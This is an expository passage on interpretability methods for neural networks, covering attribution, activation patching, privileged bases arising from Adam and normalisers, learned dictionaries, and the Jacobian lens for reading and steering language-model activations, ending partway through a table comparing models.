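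Later that year, a group that included some of the same researchers replaced the gradients with importances that the method learns. Stochastic parameter decomposition removes a random amount of each component, with a smaller permitted range for components of higher importance, and trains the importances to be as low as possible without changing the output. The researchers said they changed the method mainly because the earlier one took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. They also reported that the new method recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. However, it also restricts components to matrices of rank 1, so the improvement can't all be attributed to replacing the gradients.

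Replacing the inputs of the redundant function min(1, x₁ + x₂) with weights shows what random ablation adds. Let the output be min(1, p₁x + p₂x), with x = 1 and both weights equal to 1. The gradients and the effects of single ablations are again zero, so both weights would appear unnecessary on either test, although removing both takes the output to 0. If both importances are zero, random ablation sets each weight to a random value between 0 and 1, and the output falls below 1 half the time. Training would then raise an importance. Fully protecting either weight is enough to keep the output at 1, so the result shows that the network needs one of the two weights, but not which one.

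### What an intervention can establish

Activation patching directly measures how much the score changes when a given activation is replaced on a given prompt, so there is no approximation error to correct. This effect may not reflect how the model normally works.

Patching may put the network in a state that no prompt produces. Suppose two heads both pass on the name of the city, and a patch changes one head's output from Barcelona to Beijing. Each activation is realistic by itself, but the later layers now receive two different cities. The effect then depends partly on how those layers handle a conflict that may never have occurred in training. Replacing an activation with zero or a mean can be even more artificial, since the value itself may never occur.

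The choice of replacement can also change the conclusion. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a verification program must prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance for every combination of values the rest of the network could take over a continuous range of inputs. The conclusion then no longer depends on one replacement, but researchers still have to choose the range of inputs.

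The result also depends on what stays fixed. Standard activation patching lets all the later layers recompute, so it measures the total effect on the output. Kramár and colleagues point out that later components sometimes compensate for a patched one, which makes the total effect small even if the direct effect is large. An experiment that held the later layers at their original values would measure the component's direct contribution to the output and find it important. Both results would be correct because they measure different effects. Patching a single coordinate of an activation vector, unlike patching the whole vector, also makes the result depend on the basis.

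Measuring components one at a time doesn't show how they work together. In the redundant pair of weights, ablating either weight alone correctly gave an effect of zero, yet the output depended entirely on the pair. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate effects for single components don't establish that a circuit made from them reproduces the model's behaviour. Establishing this requires testing the whole circuit at once, with everything outside it replaced.

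## Observations and experiments on which bases suit trained networks

The effect of patching a single coordinate depends on the basis, so anyone who reports results for individual coordinates needs a reason to think that the basis suits the network. One approach is to test whether the axes a trained network already uses are special. Another is to compute new features from its activations and gradients.

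### Sources of a privileged basis

The most obvious reason for an axis to be special is an elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each coordinate separately. A ReLU, for example, allows only changes of basis that reorder and rescale the axes. The gains in LayerNorm and RMSNorm can also make axes special. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) adds the case of a frozen output matrix, which can't change to compensate for a rotation of the residual stream. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates during training, is a less obvious candidate.

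Network Dissection, a 2017 study by David Bau and colleagues, tested the axes of image classifiers. The researchers compared the image regions where a unit responded most strongly with regions that people had labelled with a concept, such as "dog" or "grass", and counted the concepts that at least one unit detected. They then applied random rotations to a layer of the classifier AlexNet and repeated the count. These rotations keep all the information in the layer, but the number of detected concepts fell as the rotation increased, and a full random rotation removed most of them. Concepts therefore lined up with single units much better than with random directions, though this doesn't show that the units were the best directions available.

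### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large language models reach values up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. If the axes of the residual stream were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over many coordinates instead. The architecture gives no obvious reason for the axes to matter, since a transformer doesn't apply an elementwise nonlinearity to its residual stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates the cause.

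Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which for coordinates with mean zero is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian distribution, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are close to Gaussian. Outliers raise it, so if 1,279 coordinates follow a standard Gaussian and one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

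The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but randomly rotating them brought it almost exactly to 3. Elhage and colleagues then changed the model or its training to test possible causes.

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Train with a normaliser that has a single shared gain and doesn't subtract the mean | Tails at least as heavy as before |
| Rotate the trained weights of that model | Almost no change from a test loss of about 3.02 |
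| Train with the same random rotation between the residual stream and every layer | Kurtosis of about 3 in the stream, heavy tails in the basis where the layers compute |
| Train with a different random rotation at every read and write | Kurtosis of about 3 in the stream, slight tails inside the layers |

The normaliser experiment rules out LayerNorm as the cause of the outliers. Rotating the trained weights shows that rounding error doesn't make the model depend on its original axes when it runs. Both models trained with rotations performed about as well as the original, so training doesn't need special axes in the stream. The outliers developed in the basis the layers shared, and nearly disappeared when the layers shared no basis. Elhage and colleagues suspected the optimiser, Adam, because it was the strongest basis-dependent operation left, but said they hadn't proved it.

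These results are mainly about outliers. A few extreme coordinates can raise the kurtosis by themselves, so a high value is little evidence that the other 1,200 or so axes line up with features.

### How Adam favours axes

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient, so on the first step all the updates are practically the same size. Suppose we use Adam with a step size of 1 to increase a function whose gradient is (3, 1). Adam's first step is (1, 1). In the rotated coordinates p = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and q = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the gradient is (2.83, 1.41) and Adam's first step is again (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Ordinary gradient ascent moves along (3, 1) in both cases.

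The blog post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a general test in which we rotate a network's parameters, train it and undo the rotation. Stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) classifies optimisers by a related test, which rotates two weight matrices that affect the output only through their product. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam that uses one scale for all the weights pass this test, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor fail it.

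Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect Adam, because it estimates each gradient's size from its square. These signed permutations are also the rewrites that Sweeney found compatible with RMSNorm's gains. Adam and the gains therefore both favour the axes in which the model stores its weights.

Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had different rotations of the query and key coordinates in each head. Under Adam, the two models diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as a pair that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed as close as the perturbed pair.

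So the optimiser's basis can affect what a network learns, but this doesn't show that features line up with axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides more direct evidence about the outliers. Its optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients before computing their running averages, so that Adam's rescaling no longer follows the model's axes. This greatly reduced the kurtosis of transformers' hidden states and nearly eliminated the outliers. The paper attributes the outliers to running averages of either the gradients or their squares, but under Singh's classification only the squares break the symmetry.

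Adam's dependence on the basis can also help training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that transformers trained worse when Adam worked in randomly rotated parameter coordinates, while an image classifier, ResNet-50, was hardly affected. Elhage and colleagues saw no such drop in performance, possibly because they rotated only the side of each weight matrix that connects to the residual stream, whereas rotating all of a layer's weights also mixes its neurons.

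Outliers also reduce precision when engineers store activations with few bits, because one large value forces coarse rounding on all the others. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip that runs a translation model with 8-bit integers. Rotating the residual stream raised the signal-to-noise ratio after rounding from about 24 to 36 decibels in every encoder layer, and the model produced the correct translation instead of garbage.

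### Which axes must match between networks

Even if Adam makes some axes special in each network, two networks needn't put the same feature on the same axis. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a condition under which individual units must match. If an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) converts one network's activations into the other's just before a nonlinearity, and another affine map does the same in the next layer, then every unit used for the task in the first network must have a counterpart in the second, up to a scale factor. With ReLUs, a unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on the data and its outgoing weights aren't all zero.

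For example, suppose one network computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and another computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Before the ReLUs, a change of basis converts one pair into the other. After the ReLUs, the first network has kinks along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, while the second has them along x₁ = −x₂ and x₁ = x₂. An affine map of the ReLU outputs can't move these kinks, so it can't convert one network's outputs into the other's.

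A further theorem requires agreement only at the final layer. If neither network has redundant units, this agreement implies that units in the earlier layers match, except for a set of weights with zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks are close enough to this ideal, and whether training tends to reach the exceptional weights.

In a transformer, the results apply to the hidden units of MLP layers and, up to the rewrites possible within a head, to attention heads, but not to individual coordinates of the residual stream. Each MLP layer multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, so its kinks lie where a weighted sum of coordinates crosses a threshold. If we rotate the stream and compensate in the weights, the kinks stay at the same inputs. Two equivalent networks may therefore have residual streams that match up to an affine map but not coordinate by coordinate.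 Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why a study of vision transformers by Kapoor and colleagues didn't find matching axes in the stream.

This supports ablating MLP units more than it supports ablating residual-stream coordinates. But a unit that matches between networks can still respond to several unrelated things, which makes its attribution hard to interpret.

### The Local Interaction Basis

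Bushnaq and colleagues compute a new basis for each layer, the Local Interaction Basis, because single neurons often respond to several features. They want directions that affect the next layer, and they want each direction to interact with only a few features there. The procedure starts at the final layer, where they subtract the mean and use the principal components, the orthogonal directions that account for successively less of the variance. For each earlier layer, they do the following:

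1. **Find the principal components.** They centre the activations, rotate the axes onto the principal components, and drop directions in which the activations hardly vary.
2. **Whiten.** They divide each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of 1.
3. **Find the singular vectors of the Jacobian.** They compute the Jacobian from these coordinates to the next layer's features at every data point and stack the results into one tall matrix. Its right singular vectors are orthogonal directions in the current layer, ordered by their total squared effect on the next layer.
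4. **Rotate and rescale.** They use these vectors as axes, drop those with almost no effect, and multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

The whitening step makes the result independent of the layer's original basis. In the original coordinates, the new axes are the eigenvectors of ΣG, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, G is the average of JᵀJ over the data, and J is the Jacobian to the next layer's features. G transforms like the Fisher matrix F, so these eigenvectors, like those of ΣF, are the same displacements in every linear basis. Principal components alone depend on the basis, because stretching one coordinate can change which direction has the most variance. The procedure assumes a Euclidean inner product only on the final layer.

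Singular vectors always give the sparsest interactions for a single data point, so the test is whether one basis gives sparse interactions across a whole dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the interactions with integrated gradients, removed the weakest until performance fell to a chosen limit, and compared the results with those for principal components.

| Model | Fewer interactions needed than with principal components? | Easier to interpret? |
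| --- | --- | --- |
| Modular addition, five transformers | Across attention, in all five; across the MLP, in three | About the same, with fewer irrelevant features |
| CIFAR-10, five image classifiers | In every layer of all five | Better at isolating one feature |
| Tinystories-1M | In all attention and MLP layers | No |
| GPT2-small | Slightly, in some layers | No |

The modular addition networks add two numbers and output the remainder on division by 113. They represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a clean feature should follow a single frequency. In the five networks, 14, 13, 18, 16 and 13 of the Local Interaction Basis's 30 features (the top ten from each of three layers) had more than 90% of their variance at one frequency. The counts for principal components were 16, 13, 18, 16 and 5, so any advantage of the Local Interaction Basis came from one network. The Local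 Interaction Basis was better at leaving out directions that vary without affecting later layers. Across the five networks' middle layers, it included 3 such directions, compared with about 14 for the principal components.

The CIFAR-10 networks sort small photographs into ten classes, with an accuracy of only 46.6% to 48.4%. In the network that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One direction in the final layer separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the network's full output did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.932 compared with 0.946 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing). When the researchers replaced each image's value in this direction with the average for its true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This supports their interpretation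 of the direction, although the replacement also gave the network part of the right answer.

In GPT2-small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions. Most of the other directions had no clear interpretation. With either basis, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions while raising the loss by less than 0.1, although they consider an increase of 0.1 large. They found no separate modules in either language model.

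The researchers suspect that the method failed on language models because it allows at most one feature per dimension. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, if only a few are active at once. A reader commenting on Apollo Research's summary of the work suggested that the gradients might have missed interactions because attention was saturated. The reply was that gradients along the whole path from a baseline gave similar results. This makes the saturation explanation less likely, but neither explanation was tested directly.

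### Attribution over learned dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders drop the limit of one feature per dimension. They approximate an activation vector as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where n is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. An encoder computes the values aᵢ from h, and a decoder stores the directions dᵢ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most of the values at zero, either by penalising their size or by keeping only the k largest, a design called TopK.

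If g is the gradient of an output with respect to h, the output's derivative with respect to aᵢ is g · dᵢ, and the feature's gradient times activation is aᵢ(g · dᵢ). The rest of g · h comes from the bias b and the reconstruction error. These numbers don't depend on the basis of h, as long as the encoder and decoder change with it. They do depend on the dictionary, which now supplies the coordinates, so the choice of dictionary has to be justified just as the choice of basis did.

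A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Anthropic researchers developed attribution graphs in 2025. The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and, for a given prompt, freezes the attention weights and the normalisers' divisors. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. The edges describe the replacement model exactly, but interventions are needed to test whether they also describe the original network.

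An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so the same activation vector can have several exact decompositions. In one example, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation vector is h = (2, 1), and the output is h₁.

| Decomposition of (2, 1) | Credit to (1, 0) | Credit to (0, 1) | Credit to (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
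| 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both decompositions use two features, so we can't choose between them by counting active features. A trained encoder always gives the same decomposition for the same vector, but an encoder from another training run might give a different one.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose found such differences in three language models, and the differences were larger for TopK autoencoders than for those that penalise the size of feature activations, even at equal sparsity. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust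 across two seeds. These results are compatible because two runs can reconstruct activations equally well with different features.

The disagreement may matter less for large effects. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in another training run, using several models, layers and dictionary sizes. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they covered subspaces that did reappear. In a synthetic model with known features, different autoencoders could recover the same subspace but find different directions within it.

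This suggests attributing effects to groups of features. Suppose one dictionary covers a plane with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with the same axes rotated by 45 degrees. For h = (2, 1) and the output h₁, the first dictionary gives credits of 2 and 0, and the second gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both total 2, because the total depends only on the part of h that the group reconstructs. A graph with one node for the plane would therefore be more reproducible than a graph with a node for each feature, but less specific. A graph of only the largest nodes could also still leave out many weak features that together have an important effect.

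Matching decoder directions isn't enough to show that two dictionaries would give the same attributions. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared autoencoders from separately trained networks and found that 98% of decoder directions had a close match. Yet an autoencoder from one network reconstructed the other's activations worse than a constant would, until McCann fitted a rotation between the two networks. These results are hard to reconcile, since a large random rotation should also have moved the decoder directions away from their matches. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same decoder weights, which then changed little during training.

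### Reporting directions instead of coordinates

Another option is to report a direction, without dividing the credit among coordinates. Hui and colleagues do this with the average gradient outer product,

M = average of ∇f(z) ∇f(z)ᵀ over a reference set of inputs z.

Here M is the average outer product of the gradient with itself, not a change of basis. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀMv is the average squared directional derivative along v. Squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions along which the output is most sensitive on average. The matrix G in the Local Interaction Basis is the same kind of matrix, summed over the next layer's features.

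The method explains the prediction at an input x by computing M^½(x − μ), where μ is the average input, and scaling the result to length 1. This weights each direction the network is sensitive to by how strongly it is present in x. For the function x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1) with μ = 0, the result points along (1, −1), whereas integrated gradients gives (1, 1).

The method was tested on neural networks that forecast El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The data came from 12,000 years of simulation with the Zebiak–Cane model of the ocean and atmosphere. The table gives the scores, where 1 is best, for one extreme event that a convolutional network forecast ten months ahead.

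| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gradient outer product | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Robustness measures how similar the explanations are for similar inputs, and coherence measures how smoothly they vary over the map. The attribution score measures whether the part of x − μ along the reported direction reproduces the change in the forecast. Integrated gradients isn't designed to produce such a direction.

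A stronger test used the ocean simulation itself. Starting from ten ordinary states, Hui and colleagues looked for small changes over three months that would raise the state's projection onto the reported El Niño direction to its value before the extreme event. They chose the changes most typical of the simulation's normal variation, as measured by its covariance. They therefore used the reported direction to measure the state and the covariance to decide how to change it. Nine of the ten runs ended with warming of 4.33 to 4.59 °C, close to the 4.45 °C of the original event, and the tenth reached 3.16 °C.

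This direction produced more warming on average than the alternatives. But for La Niña, the opposite event, the gradient did about as well, and so did an average of the states that preceded strong events, which doesn't require a neural network.

The eigenvectors depend on lengths and angles, so rescaling one feature changes the directions they describe, although rotating or reflecting the input coordinates doesn't. Hui and colleagues avoid this dependence on scale by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, so it doesn't matter whether they record a depth in metres or feet. But mixing features before standardising them can still change the directions.

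Suppose the east–west and north–south currents are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1, and a forecast rises equally with both. Standardising the currents and converting the leading eigenvector back to the original units gives the direction (4, 1). If we instead record the same currents along the two diagonals of the compass, both components have a variance of 2.5, so standardising rescales them equally and the direction becomes (1, 1) in the east–west and north–south components. Whitening with the full covariance would give (4, 1) from either record, and from any other linear change of basis. A nonlinear change, such as recording the square of a current's speed, could still alter the result.

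### Choosing frequency coordinates

Sometimes the question determines the basis. A sound recording is a list of pressure values over time, but a researcher might want to know which pitches a classifier relies on. The Fourier transform rewrites the recording as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a recording of only two samples, x₁ and x₂, the new coordinates are their sum and difference, up to scale. The attribution for x₁ − x₂, which the two samples shared equally, now goes entirely to the difference, which is the higher frequency. Both attributions are correct, but the first shows which samples matter and the second shows which frequencies do.

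For longer signals, let xₖ be the part of x at frequency k. Its gradient-times-input credit is g · xₖ, and the credits of all the frequencies sum to g · x. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline replaces g with the average gradient along the straight path from zero to x. That path is also straight in frequency coordinates, so converting the attributions requires no further runs of the network. Ablating a frequency requires a new run, but it may produce a more realistic input than ablating samples. For example, a recording still sounds natural without its background hum, while setting scattered samples to zero adds clicks.

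Most frequencies need two coordinates, one for a cosine wave and one for a sine wave. How the credit divides between them depends on which moment we choose as time zero. If the signal and the gradient both have coordinates (1, 1) at some frequency, the shares are 1 and 1. Moving time zero an eighth of a period later can turn both pairs into (1.41, 0), which gives shares of 2 and 0. The total is 2 either way, so we should report the total. For the same reason, Bushnaq and colleagues expected up to two features for each frequency in their modular addition networks, and they left the phase out of the labels.

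*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to choose the path for integrated gradients. The method splits the difference between an image and its baseline into singular components and adds the largest first. In natural photographs, the largest components usually contain the coarse shapes and the smaller ones the fine texture, although the method orders them by size, not frequency. It changes the path but still reports attributions for pixels.

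Frequency coordinates would be a poor choice for finding when a sound occurred, because each wave extends over the whole recording. One can instead cut the recording into short windows and transform each separately. Shorter windows locate the sound more precisely in time but less precisely in pitch, so the window length has to suit the question too.

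## The Jacobian lens as a test case

A language model's vocabulary can also supply directions for describing a layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives every word in the vocabulary a vector in each layer. The vectors come from a gradient, but researchers also use them to make large changes to activations. Some of those uses depend on the choice of basis.

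### One vector per word

Let uₜ be the row of the unembedding matrix W_U that scores word t. (Some entries in the vocabulary are only parts of words.) An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to a middle layer, which assumes that the middle and final layers use the same coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues first carry the activation forward with an averaged Jacobian:

J = average of ∂h_final,p′ / ∂h_p.

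Here h_p is the residual-stream vector in the chosen layer at position p in the text, and h_final,p′ is the final vector at that position or a later one. They average over positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer. The readout for an activation vector h is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh)),

where norm is the model's own final normaliser. Sorting the results gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The vector for word t is a row of W_U J, written as a column:

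vₜ = Jᵀuₜ.

If we hold the final normaliser's divisor fixed, vₜᵀδ is proportional to the first-order effect of a displacement δ on the word's score, averaged over contexts.

The lens averages Jacobians over prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses that concept in that prompt. But averaging also cancels effects of opposite sign. If an activation raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, vₜ shows no effect, even though the activation matters in every context.

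### The workspace claim and its causal tests

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the middle layers, the lens's top words often appear in neither the prompt nor the output. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", one of them is "spider".

The Jacobian lens paper defines J-space as the set of activation vectors that are sums of a few word vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights. It claims that J-space works like the global workspace of neuroscience, a small shared store of information that many specialised brain processes can read. It also claims that the model uses J-space for reporting and flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

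Their main causal test swaps two words, whose vectors vₛ and vₜ form the columns of a matrix V. They compute the least-squares coefficients c = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh, swap the two entries of c to get c*, and replace h with h + V(c* − c). Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the answer about legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

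The vector for "spider" may contain some of the vector for "8", but this is unlikely to explain the result. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than exchanging the answer words directly, by about 17% of the model's depth.

Other tests measured which tasks use the word vectors. When the model was given a Spanish passage, swapping the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" changed its answer when asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active word vectors at each position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero in the strongest version, but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

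Gurnee and colleagues also split a concept's representation into a J-space part, which holds 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. After they rescaled both parts to the same length, swapping the J-space parts put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%. This difference is partly built into the method, because a least-squares fit leaves a remainder at right angles to the word vectors it used, so the lens predicts that the remainder will hardly affect those words.

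The two-step version is better evidence because the word vectors used in the fit describe the intermediate concept, not the answer. Exchanging the J-space parts changed the answer in 61% of trials, and exchanging the remainders changed it in 28%. When the researchers exchanged the remainders but held the intermediate concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the answer changed in 6% of trials.

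### Reading with a vector and steering with it

Suppose a two-dimensional layer has word vectors (1, −1) for word A and (1, 1) for word B, and the activation vector is (1, −1). We can rewrite the layer in the coordinates a = h₁ and b = h₁ + h₂ used earlier.

| | In (h₁, h₂) | In (a, b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation vector | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Vector for A | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Vector for B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
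| Readouts of A and B | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Cosine between the word vectors | 0 | −0.45 |
| Activation as a sum of word vectors | A | ½A + ½B |
| Change in readouts on adding A's vector | +2 and 0 | +5 and −1 |
| Readouts after exchanging A and B | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 |

The readouts agree because vₜᵀh applies a functional to an activation vector, so the factors of M cancel. The rows below them differ because their operations use the word vectors as displacements or compare them with one another. Adding vₜ to an activation uses the same numbers as both a functional and a displacement, which assumes the Euclidean inner product of the current coordinates. Building an activation from word vectors makes the same assumption, so an activation with one active word in the first basis has two in the second. The exchange reverses the readouts in one basis but has no effect in the other.

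Successful steering towards a word is weak evidence that we chose the right inner product. With an inner product A, the steepest direction for the word is A⁻¹vₜ, and moving along it changes the word's readout in proportion to vₜᵀA⁻¹vₜ. This is positive for every inner product, so steering always promotes the chosen word to first order. The choice of inner product does change the side effects on other words, such as the −1 for B in the table.

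Because vₜ = Jᵀuₜ, an invertible J acts on the unembedding vectors as a change of basis would. The two pairs of word vectors in the table could equally belong to two layers of one network. Lengths and angles among the word vectors can differ between layers, but any property that stays the same under every linear change of basis is already present in the unembedding. To learn about the middle layers from the word vectors, we also need something else from those layers, such as an inner product, real activations or an intervention.

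In a transformer, the normaliser supplies an inner product, because RMSNorm allows only changes of basis that are rotations or reflections, up to scale. Murphy and Brostow prove this by asking when the next layer's weights can undo a change of basis M. If a matrix T converts the normalised h into the normalised Mh for every h, then M⁻¹T must turn every vector into a multiple of itself. A linear map does that only if the multiple is the same for all vectors, so M must change all lengths by the same factor. With LayerNorm, M can also add the same number to all of a vector's coordinates, but this doesn't affect the word vectors once the final normaliser's linear parts are folded into the unembedding.

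Murphy and Brostow conclude that a model's function fixes the angles between its word vectors, though it does so only in combination with the architecture. A network whose normaliser divided M⁻¹h by its length could compute the same outputs with a sheared residual stream, but it would not be an ordinary transformer.

### Rescaling the stream by depth

A rewrite that multiplies the residual stream by a different number at each depth also requires a change of architecture. Parsa Mazaheri's *Gathered, Not Admitted* tests how such a rewrite affects the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.5-9B. The paper doubles the stream from layer 20 onwards by doubling that layer's whole output and everything the later layers add. Each later layer reads the stream through a normaliser that removes the factor of 2, so the model still computes the same function.

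The Jacobian from layer 19 to the end should double, because the final vector has doubled and layer 19's has not. From layer 20, both have doubled, so the Jacobian should stay the same. In either case Jh doubles, and the final normaliser removes the factor of two. The measurements matched these predictions. The average diagonal entry of J changed by a factor of 2.0000 at layer 19 and 1.0000 at layer 20. No output score changed by more than 0.000014, and the percentile ranks of words in the lens readout changed by at most 0.000004. He ran the check in 32-bit arithmetic because rounding in a 16-bit format caused a drift of about 3%.

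Doubling the whole stream, including the embeddings, would leave every Jacobian unchanged, so the factor has to vary with depth. Mazaheri accepts that the rewritten network has a different architecture, but he argues that computing the same function is enough, and he excludes the size of J from his evidence.

Whether that exclusion is necessary depends on the standard. Karasan's condition considers only rewrites that the architecture allows. Those don't change J's average diagonal entry, because rotating the shared stream preserves it. Mazaheri's stricter standard excludes the entry, but it would also allow the sheared network described above, and so exclude angles between word vectors too. An analysis should therefore accept both the Jacobian's size and these angles, or neither.

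Steering strength also depends on the scale of vₜ. A fixed multiple of vₜ added at layer 19 would be twice as large in the rescaled network, although the activations there are unchanged. Murphy and Brostow avoid this by scaling vₜ to length 1 and then multiplying by the typical length of the layer's activation vectors. Exchanging two words is not affected by the rescaling, because doubling V halves the coefficients.

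### Predicted and actual effects

The Jacobians are accurate for very small steps. Murphy and Brostow compared the Jacobians of several video classifiers with finite differences and found relative errors of at most 0.00004. Steering uses much larger steps. Halfway through each of 19 language models, they added a displacement about as long as the activation vector. In 18 of the models, this made the chosen word score highest among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. The rate was 52% in Qwen3-8B, but steering at a later layer raised it to 98.7%.

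They also tested the side effects on other words. To first order, pushing along vₛ should change the score of word t in proportion to vₜᵀvₛ. The average rank correlation between these predictions and the actual changes was 0.70, compared with 0.01–0.04 after shuffling the words. The gradient predicts quite well which other words will rise most, even for a large step. This average rank correlation doesn't show whether the gradient predicts the size of the changes, or how well it does on a single prompt.

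Mazaheri's patching experiment on the larger model Qwen3.6-27B shows how much a readout can differ from the effect on an answer. Each prompt had a table pairing four languages with symbols, followed by a passage in one of the languages, and asked for that language's symbol. He replaced activations at layer 39 with those from a donor prompt, whose passage was in another language. If the model then looks up the donor's language in the original table, it gives a predictable wrong answer. The readout column below gives the average rise of the donor's language in the lens ranking, in powers of ten. The next column gives the rise in the predicted wrong answer's score relative to the other wrong answers.

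| Replaced component | Rise in readout | Rise in answer score | Answer changed as predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream | 1.83 | 2.56 | 29 of 80 |
| Output of the attention layer | 1.68 | 0.44 | 1 of 80 |
| One attention head | 1.63 | 0.35 | 0 of 80 |

The readout effects are within 12% of one another, while the effects on the answer differ by a factor of 7.4. The readout effects are this close partly because they are measured on a logarithmic scale. They correspond to rises in rank of about 68-fold, 48-fold and 43-fold, which still differ much less than the effects on the answer. Across individual trials, the correlation between the readout effect and the effect on the answer was between 0.08 and 0.27.

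Mazaheri's result is consistent with the 0.70 correlation. Murphy and Brostow added the word vectors themselves and measured word scores, which is what J approximates. Mazaheri replaced a component's whole activation and measured an answer that depends on looking up the language in a table. An average over contexts cannot represent that lookup, because the symbol for each language changes from prompt to prompt.

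### Comparing models

Murphy and Brostow compared word vectors in 23 language models from five families. In each model, they subtracted the average word vector and then computed the cosines between the vectors for 1,456 words. They scored how similar these cosines were for pairs of models from different families, where a score of 1 means the cosines are proportional.

| Vectors compared | Similarity |
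| --- | --- |
| Word vectors, first layer | 0.50 |
| Word vectors, late layers | 0.78 |
| Unembedding vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Late layers, with random weights in every layer but the trained unembedding | 0.57 |
| Late layers, with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

Much of the similarity is already in the unembedding vectors. Mapping them back to the late layers increases it, but mapping them back to the first layer reduces it below the baseline. Activation vectors compared in a similar way scored 0.76 in late layers, about the same as the word vectors.

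They then fitted a rotation from one model's word vectors to another's, using 6,000 words, and tested it on 300 others. When the models' layers differed in size, the rotation was between matching subspaces. They steered the receiving model with a rotated vector, then with its own vector for the same word, and compared the side effects on other words. The table gives the rank correlations for the rotation and for the best linear map, which can also stretch and shear.

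| Map between models | Mid-depth | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
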